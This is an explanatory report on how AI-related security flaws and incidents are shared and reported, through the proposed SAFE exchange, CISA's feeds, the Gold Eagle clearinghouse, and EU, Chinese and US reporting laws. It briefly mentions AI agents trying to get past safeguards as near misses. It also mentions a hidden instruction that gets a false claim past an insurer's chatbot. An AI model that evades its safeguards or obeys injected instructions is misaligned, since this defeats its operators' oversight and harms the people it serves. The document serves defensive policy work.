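The central idea applies well to AI agents. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that near misses would be the most valuable part of SAFE. When an agent tries to get past a safeguard and fails, there is no breach, so nobody publishes the attempt, even though other companies may run the same agent with a weaker safeguard. Those companies are in a position very similar to TWA's.

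The immunity rule is much harder to copy. A pilot has one licence and one main regulator, so the FAA can offer something valuable in return for a report. An AI company has no comparable licence and may worry more about customers and lawsuits than about a regulator's fine. SAFE's draft leaves existing legal duties in place. SAFE can promise not to assign blame, but legal protection would have to come from governments because a private body can't stop a court or an agency from assigning it.

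Removing names also protects AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so an anonymous pilot is hard to identify. If one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members reports an unusual failure, the other five may be able to guess whose model it was. SAFE's plan for organisations to publish a preliminary report within 30 days would make companies even easier to identify if it applied to near misses. Near misses would need a confidential reporting process that produces an anonymous summary.

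Volume is also a problem, because software can record near misses automatically. Suppose 500 companies each run agents that take 10,000 actions a day, and safeguards block 1% of them. That would produce 50,000 blocked actions a day, so the exchange would match NASA's annual total in two days. Most of these would be trivial, such as an agent trying to open a file that somebody had moved. Following Meserole's advice to focus on signal over volume, SAFE could ask only for cases in which the first safeguard failed and a later one worked, or in which an agent did something its owner had never seen before.

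The separation from the regulator seems the easiest to keep, since the Linux Foundation can't fine anybody. But the companies reading a report would include competitors and customers of the company that wrote it, so the analysts who see names would need to work for the exchange itself and have a duty not to share them with members.

### Who is left out

Small businesses that use AI are the largest group outside these arrangements. The insurer can join FS-ISAC, but a small online shop with the same chatbot may have nobody to attend calls or read reports, even if the retail ISAC would accept it. The shop is most likely to get a warning from the company that built or hosts its chatbot. ISACs could reach many more businesses by admitting such suppliers and letting them pass alerts to their customers. FS-ISAC already accepts companies that manage security for others.

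Open-source maintainers need the warnings more than anyone, since they can fix a component for all of its users, but they don't fit into groups that base membership on sector and revenue. LiteLLM's maintainers, for example, needed a direct warning about Trivy. SAFE looks more suitable for them than the Forum, because the alliance is open to researchers and works with foundations such as OpenSSF. Even so, volunteers are unlikely to join several groups and follow the rules of each. It would be simpler for every ISAC to appoint someone to contact the maintainer whenever a report names an open-source component.

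Among closed groups, it is mainly the AI ones that lack foreign companies. All six Forum members are American, and the government's AI-ISAC is for US critical infrastructure. Yet companies in many countries, including the US, download models from developers such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. FS-ISAC has members in 75 countries, so a closed group can work across borders, though banks in different countries already depend on one another's payment systems. Sharing attack methods with Chinese developers would be far more contentious, and export controls might forbid some of it. A warning that a model file contains malware is much less sensitive, and the developer named on the file can usually confirm it fastest.

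## Government clearinghouses and automated threat feeds

A government can warn small online shops and volunteer maintainers even if they belong to no sharing group. It also receives reports from every sector, so it could notice that a bank and a hospital have the same compromised AI gateway before either industry's ISAC does. Its intelligence agencies may know that a foreign group is preparing to use a particular flaw. The United States, however, has had trouble turning these advantages into useful warnings.

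At least one programme for sharing classified threat data has been a disappointment. In 2023 CISA gave a small number of infrastructure companies 2,315 classified pieces of threat data, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. CISA closed the programme that December, having concluded that the likely successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. It shared nothing classified in 2024.

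### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's main unclassified feed is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which began in 2016 and is free to join. An indicator is a piece of data that helps a company recognise an attack, such as a file hash. If a bank installed the malicious version of LiteLLM, the web address that received its keys would also be an indicator.

1. The bank puts the address in a STIX file, and its system sends the file to CISA.
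2. Software checks the file for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer.
3. CISA removes the bank's name and adds a score that shows how much confidence it has in the indicator.
4. CISA adds the indicator to one or more collections. Every participant can read the public collection. Another is for federal agencies, and a third is for companies that have signed a further agreement.
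5. Other participants' systems fetch the indicator and can block the address automatically.

This design is fast, but DHS OIG's figures show that use collapsed after 2020.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators fell by 93% in two years, mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million of them, stopped contributing. The agency left because of security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, which covers an earlier review by the inspector general.

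The inspector general attributed the loss of participants partly to poor recruitment. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explaining why, and one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. However, 154 of the 169 participants lost between 2020 and 2022 had already left by the 2021 count. The pause in promotion therefore can't explain most of the decline, but the earlier lack of a recruitment plan might.

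Many participants may have found the data hard to use. DHS OIG (2022) found only limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020. Participants told CISA that the volume was less of a problem than picking out the indicators relevant to their sector. The public collection alone received almost 5 million indicators in 2024, or about 13,500 a day. Some companies' security devices can't hold lists that long, and many security products don't support the latest versions of the data formats, so an indicator that reaches a company within seconds may still not get into its firewall.

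The recovery in 2024 depended largely on one private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without that platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also probably counts many indicators twice, because it adds the collections together.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. This overstates the cost per user, because some participants are ISACs that serve many companies. The inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of the service, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those interviewed found it useful, but they are far too few to show that AIS is worth the money. CISA said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close it.

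### Alerts about an organisation's own network

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre avoids much of the sorting problem with its free Early Warning service. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names. The centre compares these with threat data from public, commercial and confidential sources, and alerts the organisation if it finds a match. An alert might be about a computer that appears to have malware, or a vulnerable service exposed to the internet.

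Suppose the insurer has a British branch that runs Langflow on its own server. Early Warning could alert the branch that the server was exposed, even if the security team didn't know a contractor had installed Langflow. With AIS, the branch would receive a list of addresses that attackers use and would have to check for itself whether any of them had contacted its systems.

The service can only recognise problems that show up in its data about the internet. It would probably miss a malicious version of LiteLLM on an internal build server, unless the malware contacted an address that one of the centre's sources was watching. If the chatbot ran in the contractor's cloud account, an alert would go to whoever had registered the chatbot's address, if anyone had. It would help if organisations could also register the AI packages and models they use. But an attacker who stole this register could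 look up which companies had a vulnerable component, so the register would need strong protection.

### How Gold Eagle handles a report

AIS and Early Warning mostly help organisations notice attacks. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports of flaws from many sources, removes duplicates, ranks the flaws and passes them on. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. It covers the whole process, from scanning software for vulnerabilities to distributing patches.

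The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July and said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. Companies choose whether to take part, and Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains. A report goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Submission.** Anyone can send a report through VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating fixes. They can stay anonymous or leave contact details if they want to join the discussion with vendors, according to the law firm Steptoe.
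2. **Removing duplicates.** Gold Eagle's software looks for reports that describe the same flaw.
3. **Checking.** The software also helps to establish whether the flaw is real. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains.
4. **Ranking and fixing.** Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws matter most and help to fix them, a White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.
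5. **Distribution.** Gold Eagle is supposed to get the results to vendors, agencies and infrastructure operators. At launch, its administrators were still building a way to do this without leaks.

Gold Eagle also searches for flaws itself, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos. It is meant to divide up this work so that two companies don't pay for AI to scan the same package.

The government doesn't appear to have published any results since the launch. It would be useful to know how many reports came in, how many were duplicates and how many led to a patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that Gold Eagle needed to record a baseline immediately, or nobody would ever know whether it had helped. CERT/CC's records of older cases could still provide a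 baseline, but the comparison would be rough because AI has changed the mix of reports so much.

### How far Gold Eagle covers AI components

Gold Eagle handles flaws in software generally, many of them found by AI. The executive order refers to "software vulnerabilities", most of which will be in ordinary programs such as web servers.

A vulnerability in Langflow or an inference server should qualify as other software vulnerabilities do. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle concentrates on open-source projects, and much AI serving software is open source. It is less clear whether such a vulnerability would get much attention, because a ranking based on risk to essential services might reasonably put a flaw in a hospital's network equipment ahead of one in a chatbot tool.

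A clearinghouse is much less suited to handling malicious components. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, says companies should report active incidents through existing channels instead. McMahon emailed PyPI about LiteLLM while the attack was in progress, and waiting for a clearinghouse to remove duplicates and rank the report would have wasted time. Gold Eagle could still have searched for other projects that ran the compromised Trivy scanner and warned them.

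Model flaws are harder to classify. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* notes that US law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. That seems broad enough to cover the hidden instruction that gets past the insurer's rules for approving claims, but it is much less clear that a model giving false or dangerous advice has defeated a security control. Even if Gold Eagle accepted a report of such advice, it would also need to distribute tests and recommended restrictions, because its main output is patches and a model flaw may not have one.

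### Whether Gold Eagle has enough people

According to Moussouris, CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts for a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year.

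The government's answer is automation. The institute that hosts CERT/CC told Cybersecurity Dive that AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached its staff. That helps, but it can still leave a large backlog. Suppose 100 reports arrive each day and software correctly discards 60 of them. Ten analysts who need four hours for each report can check 20 of the remaining 40 in an eight-hour day. After 30 working days, 600 reports would be waiting, and a new one would take 30 working days to reach the front of the queue.

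Having software rank the reports by urgency would make this backlog much less dangerous. If only five reports a day looked urgent, analysts could check those the day they arrived and leave the rest. This would depend on the software recognising the urgent reports, so it would make sense for analysts to check a random sample of the low-ranked ones too.

A central ranking can also be wrong for individual users. CISA's latest directive on security updates gives federal agencies four criteria for deciding what to patch first. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that two or possibly three of these depend on the organisation, so a hospital and a bank may need to patch in a different order. This is a good argument against one compulsory list, but Gold Eagle can still tell everyone whether attackers are using a flaw, as CISA already does through its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The hospital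 would combine that information with what it knows about its own systems.

Even when flaws are ranked well, someone still has to write and install the patches. Moussouris regards handling flaws as the bottleneck, and Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws supports this view. Gold Eagle's engineers could therefore do more good by writing fixes for overloaded maintainers than by finding more flaws.

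### Overlap with private schemes

Several private schemes had already started when Gold Eagle launched. Luta Security distinguishes them by their main job.

| Scheme | Run by | Main job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinating disclosure |
| Athena | Chainguard | Organising findings |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Selling fixes |
| Gold Eagle | US government | Scanning, checking, ranking and distributing patches |

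Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the private sector is doing well enough that the government doesn't need to step in. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress assigned to warn about vulnerabilities. A new body could also add to the duplication it was meant to remove. If Akrites and Gold Eagle each send a maintainer the same flaw in different words, the maintainer has to read both reports.

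Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. Independent researchers will continue to scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers. Moussouris considers it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's work.

CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements the private schemes rather than replacing them. Dan Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes they can all cooperate and expects a flowchart showing whom to tell about each flaw and in what order. He sees Gold Eagle as a place for flaws that need national coordination, not the first place a finder would go. He told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about checking reports are probably a bit outdated, because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. That weakens the case for Gold Eagle as a filter, but Lorenc strongly supports a government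 role in telling users about flaws and what to do about them.

The government seems to have the most to add in this last role. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information could be particularly valuable to local governments and other small operators. Chainguard can warn its customers and the Linux Foundation can warn its projects, but neither has much reason to contact a rural water company that has never heard of them.

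### Trust in the Treasury

The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead this work. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice. But finders and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades, and Moussouris points out that the Treasury has neither those relationships nor a mission to coordinate vulnerabilities.

The Treasury has experience sending out warnings. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) concluded that the department's sharing in 2023 and 2024 was adequate and timely. In those two years, its office for protecting financial infrastructure distributed 118 notices and reports, or about one a week, and held monthly briefings. This is good evidence that the Treasury can warn banks, but persuading a volunteer maintainer to fix a serious flaw is a very different job.

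A better answer to the criticism is that most finders won't have to deal with the Treasury. They submit reports through VINCE, CERT/CC coordinates the cases, and CISA helps run Gold Eagle. This works as long as the Treasury doesn't interfere with how CERT/CC handles cases.

Companies may still hesitate to tell the federal government about a flaw they haven't fixed. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said companies have few details about how they would be protected if they did. The NSA's role could make them more reluctant, because the agency gathers foreign intelligence and the US government has a process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret so that its agencies can use it. The executive order doesn't exclude Gold Eagle's reports from that process. The same concern is stronger in China, where companies must report flaws to the state. The US government could easily promise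 in public that its agencies won't use anything submitted to Gold Eagle, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether they kept that promise.

### A central store of unpatched flaws

A clearinghouse also has to store records of unfixed flaws. Moussouris calls this a "bug jackpot", because an attacker who broke in would no longer need to search more than a thousand separate projects and companies. The Congressional Research Service also warns about concentrating sensitive data in federal systems. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data. According to Luta Security, access keys to CISA's Amazon cloud services recently sat in a public GitHub repository for six months.

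Part of this risk existed before Gold Eagle. VINCE already held details of unpublished flaws, and so do Anthropic and the large bug bounty platforms. A stolen list is also less valuable now, because attackers can use AI to find many of the same flaws. But Gold Eagle's list would still save them a lot of work, since its staff would have removed the false alarms and put the most dangerous flaws at the top.

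The size of the store depends on how long each flaw stays in it. If 20 confirmed flaws arrive each day and each takes 90 days to fix, the store holds about 1,800. Cutting the average to 30 days would reduce this to 600. Gold Eagle could make a break-in less harmful by accepting fewer reports, getting flaws fixed sooner, or deleting the technical details as soon as a patch is out.

The clearinghouse could also avoid holding some details. To prevent duplicate scanning, participants mostly need to know who is examining which package. A company could register that it had found a serious flaw in a package and send the full description only to the maintainer. The clearinghouse would then have more trouble spotting duplicates and checking reports, so this approach would suit companies that already check their own findings. Reports from unknown finders would still need a full review.

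### The AI playbook and the White House task force

The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook is aimed more directly at AI systems. CISA published it in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with technology companies and other agencies. The playbook explains how AI developers, providers and users can voluntarily tell CISA about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, provides checklists of what to include, and describes what CISA does with the information. The insurer could use it to report an attack on its chatbot, a kind of incident Gold Eagle isn't designed to handle.

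The playbook's usefulness depends on how well the partnership behind it works. The Record reported in 2024 that participants had complained that the partnership was slow to act on tips and had too few technical experts. Since then, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration has cut CISA heavily and frozen many of its relationships with infrastructure operators. Even if a company follows the checklists, there could be few people available to read its report.

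The newest body is the White House AI task force, or "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Geller reported that it is meant to work with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, and to address security risks while keeping the United States competitive. CISA is not part of it, which is awkward because CISA wrote the playbook and helps to run Gold Eagle.

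A company with a problem in an AI component can now report it through several federal channels, even without the planned AI-ISAC. It could send a vulnerability to Gold Eagle and an incident to CISA, but it may not know at first which it has. McMahon's investigation, for example, began with a frozen laptop. The task force could help by naming one address for all such reports, with staff who forward each one within the hour.

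## Legal duties to report flaws and incidents

The US channels for reporting AI flaws are mostly voluntary. A legal duty makes reporting mandatory and sets a deadline, so a company that reports an attack no longer looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet about one.

Reporting duties can also do harm. Government offices hold details of flaws that have no fix, and engineers may have to fill in forms while still trying to stop an attack. Most duties also start when a company becomes aware of a problem, which gives companies a reason not to look very hard.

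The broadest new duty is in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

### What a manufacturer has to report

The act calls the company that sells a product under its own name the manufacturer. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of events.

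The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning that somebody with bad intent has used a flaw in the product to attack a user or anyone else. A flaw that a researcher finds in good-faith testing doesn't count, however serious it is. If Langflow were a paid product, its maker would not have had to report the flaw when the advisory appeared, only once it confirmed an attack.

The second is a severe incident that affects the product's security. An incident is severe if it could weaken the product's protection of important data or functions, or put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. One example in the act is an attacker getting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates, which is very close to what happened to LiteLLM.

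| Report | Due | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The EU countries where the product is available and, for an incident, whether the company suspects an attack |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the problem, and what the company and its users can do |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity, impact, the attacker if known, and the fix |
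| Final report on an incident | One month after the notification | Severity, impact, likely cause and the measures taken |

According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, an unconfirmed sign of an attack doesn't start the reporting period, but the manufacturer has to assess it without undue delay. The final report on a vulnerability is due only after a fix or workaround is available. If a model flaw has neither, the report never becomes due, and the authorities may have only the general description from the third day, although they can ask for an update.

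The duty covers products that were already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, although manufacturers don't have to search old products for flaws. Continuing the duty is sensible for AI serving software, because companies often keep running a version long after its developers have stopped supporting it.

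A manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the article on fines applies only from December 2027, so the reporting duty appears to lack its main penalty for its first 15 months. Small companies will not be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to meet the later ones.

### Where the report goes

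Manufacturers report through a website that ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, opened on the day the duty began. Markovic (2026) describes a fairly basic first version in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The site is only in English, and companies have to type each report into a web form because it can't yet accept reports directly from their software.

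ENISA doesn't appear to have published any figures since the launch, so it isn't yet known how many companies have reported or how quickly. There is also no data yet to test the prediction by its executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, that the streamlined system would help build a more resilient single market.

Each report goes first to a national response team (CSIRT). The manufacturer must report to the team in the country where it makes most decisions about its products' security, and may have to submit the report again if it chooses the wrong one. A company with no base in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative there. If it has none, it uses the country of its main importer, then of its main distributor, and finally of most of its users. An American start-up whose customers download its software could easily have to go by where its users are, and it would be wise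 to work out which country that is before an attack.

ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as the national team. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), that team then forwards it to the teams in every other EU country where the product is available. The original plan, in *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), was more centralised, with companies reporting to ENISA, which would then pass the reports to the national teams.

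### When a national team may hold a report back

A manufacturer can't postpone its own report, but it can ask the first national team to wait before forwarding it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) limits when the team may agree. Forwarding the report must carry more risk than benefit, and a restriction such as a Traffic Light Protocol label must be insufficient to deal with the risk. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

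- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other effective measure within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack from it.
- The team can send the others a partial version that is good enough for them to protect their countries.
- The team is already coordinating a private disclosure of the flaw.

If the promised fix doesn't arrive within 72 hours, the team can't use the first condition to justify waiting longer. A team may also withhold a report from another national team if attackers have broken into that team's systems or it can't keep secrets, and may stop using the platform if someone has compromised it.

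Withholding details from ENISA is harder. The manufacturer has to state that attackers have used the flaw in only one EU country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent and serious security risk. Even then, ENISA learns which product is affected and the general nature of the attack.

### Open-source developers

Someone who publishes free software and makes no money from it generally has no duty to report. Outside contributors don't have one either, because responsibility lies with whoever controls the releases. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of official guidance from July, explains that a free program can still count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products, or requires users' personal data for purposes unrelated to improving the software. A donation link or an optional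 support contract is not enough.

The act has a separate category, the open-source steward, for foundations and companies that support free software which others use commercially. Stewards will have to report exploited vulnerabilities in projects they help develop, and severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for that work. This duty starts in December 2027, and stewards can't be fined for breaking it.

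A company that sells one version of its software and gives away a nearly identical one has the full duties for the paid version and only the steward's duties for the free one. Many start-ups publish AI serving software or agent tools this way. Until December 2027, if attackers exploited the same flaw in both versions, the company would have to report only the attack on the paid one.

Registries are mostly exempt because hosting a package on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. PyPI and Hugging Face would therefore have no duty under these rules to report a malicious component that somebody else uploaded, even though they may well be the first to know about it.

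### Model publishers

How the act applies to models is less clear. It covers software that users download or install, but Orrick's summary of the guidance doesn't discuss model weights. A model that comes with the code to run it looks like software, but a file containing only numbers is harder to classify, even though a flaw in it can do as much damage.

If weights count, a hobbyist who uploads a free model would probably have no duty, but a company that publishes one to attract customers to its paid services might. Someone who substantially changes a product and puts the result on the market becomes the manufacturer of the changed part. A company that sells a fine-tuned model could therefore have to report attacks that exploit weaknesses introduced by its fine-tuning.

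Hosted models are usually outside the act because the customer never receives the software. However, the act covers remote services that a manufacturer provides as part of a product, and an example in the act is a phone app that relies on an online service from the same maker. The act may therefore cover the hosted model behind an AI company's own phone app, but it usually would not cover the same model when the insurer uses it over the internet for its website's chatbot. An attack that works on both could be reportable only in the first case, which makes little sense as a way of warning users.

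### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that provide software or network equipment in China have had to report any vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw or written a fix. It also bars people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

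If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the rule requires the company to notify that supplier immediately. The EU act has a similar duty to tell the component's maker, but it doesn't apply until December 2027.

The main concern is what the Chinese state does with the reports. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry shares them with China's national response team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. That agency could therefore learn about a flaw before users can protect themselves.

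Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but those groups also have other ways to find flaws, so this is weak evidence that any particular attack used a reported flaw. The study by Cary and Del Rosso provides stronger evidence that the intelligence agency has access to the reports than that it has used them.

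An Alibaba engineer followed normal practice by privately telling Log4j's maintainers about the Log4Shell flaw. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The rule therefore gives Chinese companies a strong reason to tell the government about flaws in foreign AI components when they tell the maintainers, or even earlier.

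### Duties specific to AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents, and it places a separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the largest and most expensive to train.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
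| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National regulator |
| AI Act, most capable models | A serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
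| SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as a theft of weights that leads to injury, or a loss of control over a model that does | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State emergency office; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's financial services department |

The AI Act's figures are from the 2024 version. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July, so a provider should check the current text to see when each duty starts. Illinois has passed SB 315, a law similar to California's and New York's. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

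These laws mainly require reports after harm, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act requires them after an attack. If a fraudster used a hidden instruction to get a false claim past the insurer's chatbot, the financial loss would probably not meet the criteria in any row of the table. Under SB 53, even the theft of a frontier model's weights would have to be reported only if it led to death or injury. This threshold spares the state trivial reports, but a warning issued after an incident meets it comes too late for the first victims.

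### The US rule for critical infrastructure

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires reports from the victims of cyber incidents rather than the makers of the affected products. Once the final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect, companies in sectors such as energy, health and finance will have 72 hours to report a major incident to the agency and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

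CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. The law required a final version by October 2025, but CISA missed that deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Companies complained that the proposal was too broad and overlapped with other reporting rules. A company making plans would need to check whether a final rule is in force and whom it covers, because both may have changed since the 2024 proposal.

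CIRCIA could help CISA notice that victims in different sectors used the same compromised AI component, but only if the victims knew the component was the cause and named it in their reports.

### From Monday noon

Suppose a Dutch vendor sells a model-serving product that customers in the EU, China and the United States install on their own servers. At noon on Monday, the vendor's engineers learn of a flaw in the product and confirm that attackers are exploiting it. They release a fix at noon on Friday.

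| Deadline | What is due | Recipient | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fixed hour | A warning, with protective steps where necessary | Affected users | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Tuesday noon | Early warning | Dutch response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Wednesday noon | Vulnerability report | Chinese industry ministry | China's 2021 rule |
| Thursday noon | Notification | Dutch response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
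| Friday, two weeks after the fix | Final report | Dutch response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |

The Chinese report would have been due even earlier if the vendor had found the flaw before the attacks. A vendor that discovered it at noon on the previous Friday would have had to tell the Chinese ministry by noon on Sunday, while the EU reporting period would still have started on Monday.

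The vendor's customers may also have reporting duties. If the attackers took personal data, an EU customer would normally have 72 hours from learning about it to tell its data protection regulator. An American hospital would have 72 hours to tell CISA if CIRCIA's rule were in force and covered the hospital. These periods might start days after the vendor's, because the customers would first have to find out that they were affected.

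The AI laws would probably not require a report. If the product were a high-risk AI system and the attack seriously injured someone, a report could be due 15 days later. SB 53 would set the same deadline for a qualifying incident if the vendor were also a frontier developer. From January, the RAISE Act would require a large frontier developer to report by noon on Thursday.

### Which duty would catch a compromised component

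Of these laws, the Cyber Resilience Act fits a compromised component best, because its definition of a severe incident includes malicious code in a product. China's rule covers vulnerabilities, which do not clearly include a package altered by an attacker. CIRCIA would require some of the victims to report. The AI laws would apply only if the compromise led to much more serious harm, and the frontier laws would not cover most component makers.

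Even the Cyber Resilience Act has a large gap. LiteLLM has a free version and a paid one. Under the guidance that Orrick describes, its developer would have only a steward's duties for the free version, and those duties had not started when attackers published the malicious release in October 2026. A company that had built that release into its own paid product would have had to report the problem, but only after discovering it.

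The deadline is also too late to stop installations. In October, people could install the malicious LiteLLM release from PyPI for only about half an hour after LiteLLM noticed the attack, but an early warning would not have been due until a full day after. A warning sent then could have helped national teams find victims whose keys needed replacing, but it could not have prevented any downloads from PyPI. A duty to alert the registry within an hour would do more against this kind of attack, and the maker could report to the government afterwards.

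A 24-hour deadline is more useful for vulnerabilities. CISA listed the Langflow flaw a week after attackers began looking for vulnerable servers. If a manufacturer had confirmed an attack on the first day, European teams would have had an early warning six days before the listing.

### The risk of telling governments too early

In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the EU's plan to make companies report unpatched flaws within 24 hours. They warned that dozens of government bodies would hold the reports, that attackers would try to steal them, and that governments might use them for spying. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence. The final act requires strict handling of information about unpatched flaws, but its reporting articles contain no such ban.

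The act's supporters have a good answer to part of this criticism. The duty to report flaws covers only those that attackers are already using, so silence mainly keeps the people defending systems uninformed. The early warning also requires very little technical detail. These limits make the EU rule much less dangerous than China's, which gives the state information about flaws that may not have been exploited yet.

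Each additional recipient still raises the risk of a leak. If a product is available in all 27 EU countries, 27 national teams and ENISA could receive the report. Using the earlier illustrative figure of a 0.1% chance of a leak per party per week, the chance of at least one leak in two weeks would be 1 − 0.999^56, or about 5%. A single leak could allow hundreds of groups to exploit a flaw that only one was exploiting before.

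AI also makes vague reports more dangerous. A vague tip was enough for Chainguard to find the PHP flaw overnight, and a notification that names the product and describes the general nature of the flaw reveals considerably more. The European Commission expects reports to contain enough to build an attack only in rare cases. If national teams took the risk from vague reports seriously, they might have to use the exception often, and the other countries would get their warnings later.

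It seems better to keep the 24-hour deadline but ask for as little as possible at first. A national team can find exposed servers and advise their owners to disconnect them if it knows the product, the affected versions and a workaround. It rarely needs to know how the attack works before there is a fix.

### Many reports about one flaw

With the single platform, a manufacturer doesn't have to report the same event to 27 countries. The platform doesn't replace reports under other laws, such as those on personal data, essential services and financial companies. The European Union encourages but doesn't require its member countries to create one national entry point for several of these reporting duties.

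Shared components create another kind of duplication. Suppose 50 vendors build the same inference server into their products, and attackers exploit the same flaw in all of them. If every vendor files an early warning, a notification and a final report, the authorities receive 150 documents about one flaw. Some of this duplication is useful, because each vendor identifies a different product whose users need a warning. But they would see the common cause much faster if the form had a field for the component's exact identifier, such as a package URL. ENISA could also use that field to alert everyone who had registered the component, including vendors that have not been attacked yet.

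### Whether the reports return as warnings

The EU act requires manufacturers to warn affected users, and where appropriate all users, as well as the authorities. The warning should be machine-readable where that makes sense, so that a scanner could read it. If the manufacturer doesn't warn users in time, the national teams may do so.

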